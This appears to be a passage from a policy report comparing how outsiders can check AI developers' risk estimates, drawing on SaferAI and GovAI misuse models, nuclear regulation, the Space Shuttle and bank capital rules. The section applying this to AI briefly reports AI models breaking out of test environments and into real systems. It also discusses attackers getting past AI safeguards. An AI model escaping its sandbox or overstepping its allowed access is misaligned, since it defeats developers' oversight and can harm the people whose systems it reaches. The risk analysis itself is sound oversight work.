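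The better reply is to calculate a break-even value. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw. The disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, so to stay within that limit, its probability given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a separate argument. The same calculation for the invented model, with a threshold of 1%, shows when the arbitrary number matters.

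| Confidence in the developer's argument | Risk given a flaw that would bring the total to 1% |
|---|---|
| 95% | 18% |
| 80% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 1.9% |

At 95% confidence, the decision is the same whether the reviewer says 2% or 10%. At 50%, the reviewer's 2% is just enough to cross the threshold. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much confidence the argument deserves, and we have some evidence on that. Anthropic graded four threats in February 2026, and the supporting arguments for at least two had serious flaws: the survey on automated research, and the filters that did not run on the contractor platforms. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they make 95% seem too high.

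A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt if it does not fail for the same reasons as the first. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 0.25% if the flaws are independent, but about 1.2% if a fifth of each argument's risk comes from a flaw they share. Shared flaws are a particular problem when the second opinion comes from an AI model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging all three models' forecasts reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts.

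## Building a separate model of AI misuse risk

A second argument helps most if its flaws differ from those of the first, so a reviewer has good reason to build a model without using the developer's. By first listing who might attack, the reviewer may think of the contractor with unfiltered access, whom the invented misuse model omits. If one of that model's 20 attackers a year is such a contractor, about 1.4 attackers a year get through instead of 0.4, and the risk rises from 0.1% to about 0.35%.

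Outsiders have published several models of AI misuse risk. The research organization SaferAI has built nine for cyberattacks, and GovAI, a research center for AI governance, has published one for bioterrorism and one for computer worms. All of them estimate how much AI in general adds to a risk. None gives a figure for a single company's AI models, because that would require information only the company has.

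### SaferAI's six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* defines risk as the frequency of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm if it does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to cyberattacks and measures harm in dollars a year.

1. Choose scenarios. SaferAI combined types of attacker, target and method, and kept combinations that were realistic, common in the past and likely to benefit from AI.
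2. Split each scenario into the four risk factors, from the number of attackers to the damage per successful attack.
3. Estimate the baseline. SaferAI used a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, and relied mostly on data from before criminals widely adopted it.
4. Pick measurable indicators of what AI can do. SaferAI used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them.
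5. Estimate the uplift. Experts judge what each risk factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve a benchmark task of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by *Monte Carlo simulation*, which runs the model on many random draws from the experts' ranges.

The model needs a baseline because some of the harm would happen without AI. In the invented misuse model, 0.4 attackers a year get past the safeguards and 5% of them complete the work. If 2% of those attackers would have completed it without AI, then 0.04 of the 0.1 percentage points of risk is not due to the developer, and the uplift is 0.06 points.

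SaferAI also splits the probability of success into the steps an attacker has to complete, which come from a standard catalog of attackers' tactics. An attack succeeds only if every step does:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | step n−1)

Each expert estimates the chance that an attacker who has completed one step will complete the next, so multiplying the estimates does not assume that the steps are independent.

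To estimate the uplift, SaferAI ran a *Delphi study*, in which experts estimate separately, discuss one another's reasons and then estimate again. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each value, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible figures, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, led the discussion. Each expert had to give 50 such sets of numbers for a single scenario, so SaferAI ran the study for only one of the nine scenarios.

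### A ransomware model in numbers

The experts worked on a ransomware scenario in which criminals copy and encrypt a small or medium-sized firm's data, then demand payment. These are SaferAI's best guesses for the baseline, without AI.

| Risk factor | Best guess | Running product, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups that attack in this way | 10 | 10 groups |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 2,000 attempts |
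| Chance of completing all five technical steps (60%, 50%, 70%, 65% and 80%) | 11% | 218 successful attacks |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 66 ransoms |

If each victim paid about $100,000, the amount SaferAI assumes these groups aim for, the ransoms would total about $6.6 million a year. The model counts the victims' recovery costs separately.

The figure of 10 groups rests on several assumptions. SaferAI assumed that about 700 individuals and groups rent ransomware from its makers, and that about 200 of these are groups of the right size. It then assumed that 40% of those groups attack firms of this size, that 40% of those attackers both copy and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups left get in by the method in the scenario. The result falls to 1 group with lower shares and rises to 40 with higher ones.

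The number of attempts is also uncertain. SaferAI calculated 150 from the working time such a group has, 350 from the number of successful attacks in the past, and 400 from how often a group would need a success to stay motivated. It settled on 200, giving the first figure more weight. The second and third calculations divide a number of successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%. If the true rate were 20%, they would give half as many attempts for the same number of successes. Past data can therefore support the number of successful attacks reasonably well without showing whether attackers try often and usually fail, or try less often and succeed more. The uplift depends on which is true, because an AI that makes attacks more reliable helps attackers less if they already succeed often.

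Multiplying best guesses is also not the same as calculating the expected damage. For quantities such as the number of groups, SaferAI uses a distribution whose average is

average = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6

Treating SaferAI's ranges as hard limits, for simplicity, gives an average of 13.5 groups making 229 attempts each, or about 3,100 attempts a year. That is about 50% more than the 2,000 in the table. The ranges extend much further above the best guesses than below them, and a calculation using only the best guesses leaves this out.

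The table also shows that AI could make the largest difference by increasing the number of groups and attempts, which has no fixed ceiling. The success rate is already 11%, so even if AI made every technical step certain, the same number of attempts could produce only nine times as many successful attacks. This is probably part of why the nine experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and why their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Hacking benchmarks can't settle two of their disagreements. Some expected AI to bring in new groups, while others thought that a reputation among criminals was a bigger barrier than skill. They also disagreed about whether existing groups would want to attack more often, since every attack adds to the risk of getting caught.

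Some of the experts' answers look like mistakes. For one factor, an expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. In a panel of nine, one such answer can noticeably change the result.

### AI systems in place of experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the panel with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it prompted to answer as five different security specialists. It asked for only one round of estimates because a second round did not improve them much. A human expert then checked all the values for implausible ones.

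SaferAI collected estimates from both human and simulated experts for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another, and sometimes gave a smaller uplift for a more capable AI, although they had been told that this AI could do everything the weaker one could. When SaferAI ran the whole model on each set of estimates, the human estimates produced a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. Nobody knows the true values, so the human estimates are not necessarily right, but a regulator who received only the simulated ones would see a much smaller increase in risk.

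The five personas also came from one AI model, so they were not independent experts, which may explain why they agreed so closely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a second role in the project, because SaferAI used its Cybench score to define the state of the art. There is no evidence that this biased the estimates, but a reviewer checking Anthropic's risk figure should not use Anthropic's own model to produce the second figure. Switching to another company's model would help only somewhat, because the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini are strongly correlated.

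### Results of the nine models

With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. With an AI that could solve every benchmark task, the estimates were significantly higher still.

The estimated risk fell in the two exceptions, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder attackers who were already skilled. However, part of the fall may come from the experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. Changing a range in this way lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. In the ransomware example, narrowing the range for the number of groups from 1–40 to 8–12 would cut the average from 13.5 to 10.

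SaferAI deliberately chose scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers, so "seven of nine" is also not the share of cyberattacks that AI makes worse. Its researchers call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which attacks to defend against first. But the simulated experts gave lower estimates than the human experts mainly for quantities, so scenarios in which AI mostly increases the number of attacks could rank too low.

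### From a trial result to the risk of an epidemic

GovAI's two models start from the result of a hypothetical experiment instead of a benchmark score. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) covers attacks in which an individual or a group of up to five people engineers a virus. Its model has six factors: the number of people with a given level of training, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. An epidemic here means more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years.

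Righetti then supposes that a randomized trial finds that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI helps people produce attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. The estimates assume that nobody has taken further precautions, and the brackets give 90% ranges.

| | Baseline | With both AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
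| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Probability of an epidemic, per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers' median probability, per year | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Reviewers' median expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, gave their own values after reading the report. Their medians are close to Righetti's, but these values are not fully independent because the reviewers had just read Righetti's reasoning.

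The additional 12,000 expected deaths a year are equivalent to about $100 billion, the level of damage that OpenAI's safety framework uses to define severe harm. A developer that ran the trial and got this result could therefore compare it with its own threshold, which it could not do with a score on a biology exam.

The sevenfold increase is probably more reliable than either probability. The top of each probability's range is at least 70 times the bottom, but much of this uncertainty comes from factors that Righetti keeps the same in both columns, such as the chance that an attack starts an epidemic (10% to 40%). These factors largely cancel out when one column is divided by the other. The increase still depends on judgments that the trial could not test. For example, Righetti assumes that people without a doctorate in laboratory biology would be about twice as likely to try if they had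 the AI. They would still be much less likely to try than biologists with doctorates, which helps explain why the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold.

### The added damage from computer worms

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, model worms that destroy or encrypt data. They divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class i, they multiply the probability that it could launch such a worm within a year by the probability that at least one member would be willing to:

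pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

expected damage = P(at least one attack) × damage per attack

The second line counts a year only once even if two classes attack in it. In the hypothetical experiment this time, AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write the powerful attack code that such worms need, given three months of full-time work. Halstead and Righetti consider this code the main obstacle to building a worm. They assume that anyone can download the AI and that it has no safeguards.

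The estimates of capability and willingness came from Halstead and Righetti and from a small survey. The survey's first wave, in the summer of 2025, had 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts, and its second, that winter, had 13 superforecasters and 4 experts. Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage per attack themselves, at $1 billion to $150 billion. In the model, the added damage from the first major attack is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. For comparison, two worms of this kind have done at least $1 billion in damage since 2009. WannaCry did about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, so the historical average is on the order of $1 billion a year.

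The panel also forecast when AI would reach this level. The report's summary gives median dates of 2029 for the superforecasters and 2031 for the experts, but a later chapter gives 2030 and 2032. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced working attack code for a set of known browser flaws twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April, did so 181 times on the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative and find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would already reach the level in the forecasts. Given Mythos's results, the higher of SaferAI's two capability levels is probably a better guide to the present than the one from October 2025.

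The missed date does not undermine the $1 billion to $10 billion estimate, which describes what happens *if* AI reaches this level, regardless of when. A developer's risk figure that combined this estimate with timing, for example by giving the capability a 5% chance of arriving within a year, would have gone out of date along with the forecast. Outside modelers should therefore publish the conditional estimate separately, so that anyone can update the date without redoing the rest.

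### Asking for the total directly

A reviewer could instead ask experts directly for the overall risk. This takes less work than building a model, and experts can take into account ways of causing harm that the model leaves out. Halstead and Righetti asked both kinds of question, so their survey gives some evidence on whether the model was worth building.

| Direct question about 2026 | Group | Baseline | With the AI capability |
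|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing $10 billion or more in damage | Experts | about 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The direct answers imply that AI would multiply the risk by about 3 to 5, which is consistent with the model's result that the capability greatly increases the risk. The direct question showed this about as well as the model did, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the same people answered both kinds of question.

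The direct estimates of total damage, by contrast, give a baseline of $10 billion to $15 billion a year, which is at least ten times the historical average and which Halstead and Righetti consider implausible. Much of the gap could come from the median superforecaster's answer that there was a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That answer alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected damage, at least as much as everything in the historical record. People find it hard to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, but the choice between them would determine most of the result here.

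The model avoids this problem only because its authors capped the damage at $150 billion. If a trillion-dollar worm is possible, that cap makes the model's estimate too low. So the two methods differ mainly in how they treat the worst case, which would have been hard to see using only one of them. A reviewer with the resources should ask both kinds of question and look closely at any large difference instead of averaging the answers.

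### Weak indicators and adapting opponents

Benchmarks are a weak basis for estimating real attacks. SaferAI had no suitable benchmark for deceiving people or negotiating a ransom, so it asked experts to extrapolate from hacking tasks. Even converting benchmark results into a capability level takes some improvisation. The best system on BountyBench had solved the tasks that SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

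SaferAI's researchers accept that nobody has objective data linking benchmark scores to real risk. They would prefer controlled studies that compare attackers with and without AI, but point out that these are expensive and sometimes impossible, since no one can recruit a leading state's spies for a trial. Such studies also measure only existing AI systems, while a benchmark's harder tasks can stand for future ones. This is a fair defense of using benchmarks for forecasting, but it is less convincing for checking a developer's figure for a current model. GovAI's approach seems better for that purpose, since a trial is closer to the real danger.

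A second criticism is that SaferAI's models are static. Attackers and defenders respond to each other, but the models leave out defenders' reactions. SaferAI's researchers reply that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders and that someone could add defense to the models later. They also expect to have to update or retire models as crime changes. In a more detailed analysis, Halstead and Righetti argue that AI can help defenders find flaws and write patches, but does less to speed up how quickly users install them. They therefore expect a more capable AI to raise the risk from worms for between two weeks and three months after its release. After that, it could raise or lower the risk, partly because developers can use the same AI to fix software before releasing it.

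They also model only the first major attack, because it might lead to better security or to imitators. This keeps the model simple, but the result leaves out damage from any later attacks that year, which anyone comparing it with a developer's annual figure would have to allow for.

### What only the developer can supply

An outside model's estimate can be compared with a developer's figure only if both use the same baseline. SaferAI measures uplift relative to a world without useful AI, GovAI uses a world in which AI stops improving, and Anthropic measures marginal risk relative to a world that already has its rivals' models. All three could therefore give very different numbers for the same attack and still be right.

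The most important input that outsiders lack is the strength of the safeguards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* assumes that attackers have full access to everything the AI can do, on the grounds that determined people can currently get around most safeguards. It suggests multiplying the result by the probability of getting such access once safeguards improve. In the invented misuse model, assuming full access replaces the developer's 0.02 with 1, which raises the risk from 0.1% to about 5%. An outside figure without this input could therefore be fifty times too high, or about right if the AI's weights were public or stolen.

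Developers also have detailed test results, but many publish only an overall score. SaferAI therefore had to guess which Cybench tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably solve, based on its overall score of 55% on the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran. Developers can also see attempts at misuse on their own platforms, including failed ones. For its ransomware model, SaferAI had to estimate the number of attempts mainly from how much working time ransomware groups have, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet.

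An outside modeler doesn't have to guess these values. For the invented misuse model, the reviewer could publish the result as

expected catastrophes per year = 0.05 × share of attackers who get past the safeguards

and ask the developer for the missing share and the evidence behind it. At 2% the risk is 0.1%, and at 20% it reaches the 1% threshold. The developer would then have to defend one number that testers can check, and the outsiders would remain responsible for the rest of the model.

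## Independent accident probabilities in nuclear power and spaceflight

An outside modeler of AI misuse has to leave unspecified any inputs that only the developer knows. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has filled in most of the equivalent inputs for nuclear plants. Like some bank supervisors, it has *shadow models*, which are risk models that a regulator builds and runs itself, alongside the ones the regulated companies use.

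### The regulator's own plant models

The NRC's Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models estimate how often a reactor's core would suffer damage. Each model combines two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from a disturbance, such as the loss of grid power, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and works backward to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Analysts then enter how often disturbances happen, equipment fails and staff make mistakes, using standard values except where a plant differs.

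The NRC's *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* reports that 75 models covered all 99 operating reactors as of 2015. The operators' models usually describe each system in more detail, but the NRC's sometimes cover common-cause failures and losses of grid power more thoroughly.

If an operator volunteers its results, NRC staff compare the total, the chance of core damage after each type of disturbance, the combinations of failures that contribute most, and the importance of each component. This is a much better check than comparing totals alone, because two models can reach the same total for different reasons.

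Keeping the models current is a lot of work. The NRC aims to make significant updates to 10 to 12 of them a year, but in 2015 it updated only six. At that rate, updating all 75 would take more than 12 years. Only 22 of the models covered fires inside the plant and external hazards such as earthquakes, so the independent figure for most plants left out whole classes of accident.

### Rating an inspection finding

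The NRC uses the models when an inspector finds that poor work by an operator has left equipment broken or degraded. Its Significance Determination Process estimates how much the fault added to the plant's normal risk:

added risk = (core damage frequency with the fault − normal frequency) × years the fault lasted

The result determines a color. NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) gives these limits, with a second set for large early releases of radioactivity.

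| Color | Significance | Added core damage frequency, per year | Added large early release frequency, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | up to 1 in 1,000,000 | up to 1 in 10,000,000 |
| White | Low | above Green, up to 1 in 100,000 | above Green, up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Yellow | Moderate | above White, up to 1 in 10,000 | above White, up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Red | High | above 1 in 10,000 | above 1 in 100,000 |

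"Very low" and "low" are also Anthropic's words for its risks, but here they have numerical limits.

Suppose a broken pump raises a plant's core damage frequency from 2 in 100,000 per year to 10 in 100,000 per year, and stays broken for a tenth of a year. The added risk is 8 in a million, which is rated White. If the operator can show that the pump failed only three days before its repair, the added risk falls to about 0.7 in a million, which is rated Green. The regulator and the operator could therefore agree on every failure rate and still reach different colors because they disagree about when the pump broke.

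An NRC panel assigns a preliminary color rating. If it is above Green, the operator can respond in writing or at a public conference before the panel makes its final decision, and can appeal afterward. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem. If the operator doesn't supply enough information in a reasonable time, the panel decides using the best information available, so an operator cannot block a rating by withholding evidence. For findings that are hard to quantify, the NRC has a separate procedure with qualitative criteria.

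At Arkansas Nuclear One, the operator responded to a finding with its own fire model and assessment of the finding's significance. The NRC asked for more information, which it received in August and November 2003. It considered the operator's analysis as evidence but made the final decision itself, rating the finding White.

### The Lewis review

An older dispute shows more clearly why two nuclear figures can differ. In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which pioneered this kind of modeling for reactors and put the risk of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. After a congressman expressed misgivings, the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California. Its seven members included past critics of the study, past defenders, and people who had not been involved.

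Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the Reactor Safety Study's method sound but could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure, however, that its uncertainty range of a factor of five was "greatly understated", which they blamed on thin data, poor statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures. They did not offer a replacement range.

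The worst example was the chance that three neighboring control rods all fail to go in when the reactor needs to shut down. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. The study calculated two extremes and took their geometric mean:

- If the rods fail independently, all three fail with probability (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹².
- If 1% of single failures affect every rod, all three fail with probability 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶.
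- The geometric mean is √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

An ordinary average of the same two extremes is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher solely because of the averaging method. Lewis and colleagues called the lower extreme absurd, and it does assume away the problem the calculation was supposed to measure. The regulator, the NRC, was overconfident in this case, and Lewis and colleagues also criticized its staff for their "stubborn defense of this indefensible calculation".

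Operating experience provided a second figure for failure of the whole emergency shutdown system. NRC staff counted one such failure, found during a test at a German reactor, in 659 reactor-years, a rate of 0.0015 a year. With monthly tests, a failed system would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that it would be broken when needed was 0.0015 × 2/52, or about 6 in 100,000. This was four to five times the study's estimate.

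Lewis and colleagues thought this newer type of analysis far better than the study's, but one failure is not much evidence. If the study's lower estimate had been right, the chance of at least one failure in that period would still have been about one in five. The group recommended publishing bounds instead of a single number in such cases and carrying the uncertainty through to the final result.

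The Commission responded in January 1979, four months after the report. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), informed Congress that it had withdrawn its endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. The Commission told staff not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, and to look for past decisions that had relied on them. Staff could still use the method to compare designs or types of accident, and the Commission supported using it more widely. This distinction was sensible because an error that affects two designs equally cancels out when they are compared, but still distorts an estimate of total risk.

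The nuclear industry thought the study too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the study, but concluded that the study's average was probably 12 times too high. It also accepted the main criticism, concluding that the study's error bars were 13 times too small.

Later experience suggests a higher figure. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts three accidents with core melting (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, a rate of 1 in 5,000, which is four times the study's estimate. If 1 in 20,000 had been right for every reactor, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%. The comparison is rough, because the study covered American reactors and Chernobyl was a Soviet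 design. A fourfold error is within the study's stated uncertainty of a factor of five, so the record doesn't show how badly the study understated its uncertainty. But two of the three accidents had causes that the models of the time left out. At Three Mile Island the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, and at Chernobyl the operators took actions that no existing analysis covered.

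### The Space Shuttle estimates

The disagreement within NASA was much wider. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

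Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Source | Chance per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

He based his own estimate on test records. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the probability of failure at 1 in 500 or higher per engine per mission.

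The range safety officer, who was responsible for launch safety, counted 121 failures among nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. He thought careful selection and inspection might get the failure rate below 1 in 100. The managers' figure did not rest on a comparable count. NASA officials replied that those rockets were unmanned, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". This reply confuses how safe the vehicle had to be with how safe it was. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a NASA paper, traces the problem to the Apollo program, when the agency found its risk estimates disturbingly high and stopped making them to avoid public concern.

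NASA lost two Shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, in 135 flights. The chance of losing two or more was about one in a million if the risk was 1 in 100,000 per flight, and about 39% if it was 1 in 100, so the losses clearly favored the higher of the two disputed estimates.

Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk at key flights. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the recalculated risk for the first flight was 1 in 12. The risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and it fell substantially only after the accidents had exposed them. The total risk rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's insulating foam, because more debris then struck the vehicle.

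The retrospective figure depends on hindsight, and an analyst who knows which parts failed may give them too much weight. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle program, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time" (in an interview reposted by collectSPACE). His claim is only partly convincing, because one of the earlier analyses that Benjamin and colleagues list had predicted 1 in 35.

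A run of successes also made the risk look smaller. If the true risk was 1 in 12 per flight, the 24 safe flights before Challenger had only about a 12% chance, compared with 79% at 1 in 100. The record therefore favored the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 over 1 in 12 by about six to one. Near misses were more informative. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, in one case to a depth of a third of their radius, and officials described this as a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage was a warning that nobody understood how they behaved.

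### Applying this to AI

The NRC's formula for rating a fault would work for lapses in AI safeguards. In the invented misuse model, an attacker with unfiltered contractor access raised the annual risk from 0.1% to about 0.35%. If that access lasted eleven months, the lapse added about 0.2 percentage points. A regulator could publish this number along with the developer's reply without first settling the developer's total risk. It would need its own thresholds for the color ratings, because a core melt and a catastrophic AI attack are different harms.

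Feynman's objection about the seals also applies to AI incidents. A model that breaks out of a test environment without causing serious damage has still done something its developer did not expect, so the lack of serious harm so far is weak evidence of safety. Anthropic was right to raise its misalignment grade after its models broke into real systems.

The numbers inside a nuclear model are much harder to reproduce for AI. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and a plant's design changes slowly. AI developers release new models every few months, the failure rates of old safeguards may not apply to them, and attackers look for whichever weakness remains. The NRC's 255-day target is also longer than the three to six months between Anthropic's Risk Reports. An AI regulator would probably have to follow Lewis and colleagues' advice to publish bounds when data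 are scarce and rely more on comparisons, such as which of two safeguards removes more risk.

It should also allow for causes that no one has thought of. For several technologies, Benjamin and colleagues estimate the ratio of total early risk to the part that analysts could have modeled. The ratio was about 5 for the Shuttle before Challenger, 10 for the Soyuz rockets, which Soviet engineers developed under extreme time pressure, and 1 for the American Delta rocket, which reused proven technology. AI development resembles Soyuz more than Delta. Multiplying the invented model's 0.1% by 5 to 10 gives 0.5% to 1%, and the top of that range reaches the 1% threshold. Rockets aren't a reliable guide to the right multiplier for AI, but using no multiplier means assuming a ratio of 1 for a new technology, the same as for Delta.

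Agreement between a regulator's model and a company's can also be very weak evidence that either is right. The NRC checks its models against the operators' and took its fire model for at least one plant, Vogtle, from the operator's. For its full-scope study of a single plant, the NRC relied on information the operator volunteered. It also works with the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, on the technical issues behind the main differences between the two sets of models. Idaho National Laboratory describes these as the issues that most affect the core damage frequencies both sides calculate.

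This cooperation removes mistakes, such as a model that doesn't match the plant, but it can also leave both models with the same untested assumptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry, complained that plant risk studies assumed that reactor pressure vessels could not fail and that aging did no damage.

An AI regulator that depended on the developer's test results could limit this problem by recording its own risk estimate before seeing the developer's. If it then published that estimate and any later revisions, with a reason for each change, readers could see whether the two had agreed from the start or only after the regulator adopted the developer's assumptions.

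## Regulators' models and capital floors in banking

Bank supervisors require a bank to use more shareholders' money to fund loans that appear riskier, so a low risk estimate saves the bank money. Loans default often enough for researchers to measure how far banks' estimates fell short.

### Why a risk estimate sets a bank's capital

A bank's *capital* is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders instead of depositors and other lenders. When borrowers default, capital absorbs the losses first. A bank that has lent $100 million, using $92 million of deposits and $8 million of capital, can lose up to $8 million and still repay its depositors. Governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue banks, so the public bears part of the cost when a bank fails. Without regulation, a bank would therefore probably hold too little capital.

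The Basel Committee, where supervisors from major economies agree on common standards, issued its first rules in 1988. They put each asset into a class with a fixed *risk weight* of 0%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100%:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

Company loans had a risk weight of 100%, so a $100 million loan required $8 million of capital whether the borrower was financially sound or close to failure. Riskier loans earned more interest for the same capital, which gave banks a reason to prefer them.

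Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks calculate the weights with their own models if the supervisor approved. The main input is the *probability of default*, the chance that a borrower defaults within the next year. In the simpler version, the bank estimates only that probability and the rules set the other inputs. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and what share of that the bank would lose. Safe loans then need less capital than risky ones, if the estimates are right.

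### German loans before and after approval

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested banks' estimates using the order in which German supervisors approved the models. Of 1,603 banks, 45 large ones applied to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others still under fixed weights. The bank reported default probabilities for both groups, but only the estimates for approved portfolios affected its required capital.

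| Loans of the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate set the capital | Estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range over the five years | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |

The loans with the lower estimates defaulted more often. They also carried higher interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk and charged for it without reporting it.

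The two groups contain different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also compared different banks' estimates for the same company in the same year. Estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not, enough to cut the capital requirement by about 12.5% to 17.5%. They fell much further short of actual default rates. Using those rates would have raised required capital for the approved portfolios by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The recession during this period does not explain the gap, because the same banks' estimates for their other loans were about right or slightly too high.

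Supervisors had examined all the approved models, and these predicted which borrowers would default better than the others did. A model can therefore rank risks well and still underestimate all of them. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud, and found that a bank's estimate for an existing borrower did not change significantly when the portfolio moved to the new rules. The underestimation was worse for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before, and a supervisor who approved a model on its past record could not have seen this difference.

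The banks' estimates, like finance ministries' forecasts, were least reliable where they had consequences. An AI developer's record of accurate grades would therefore be weaker evidence once a regulator tied releases to those grades.

### Different banks, same borrower

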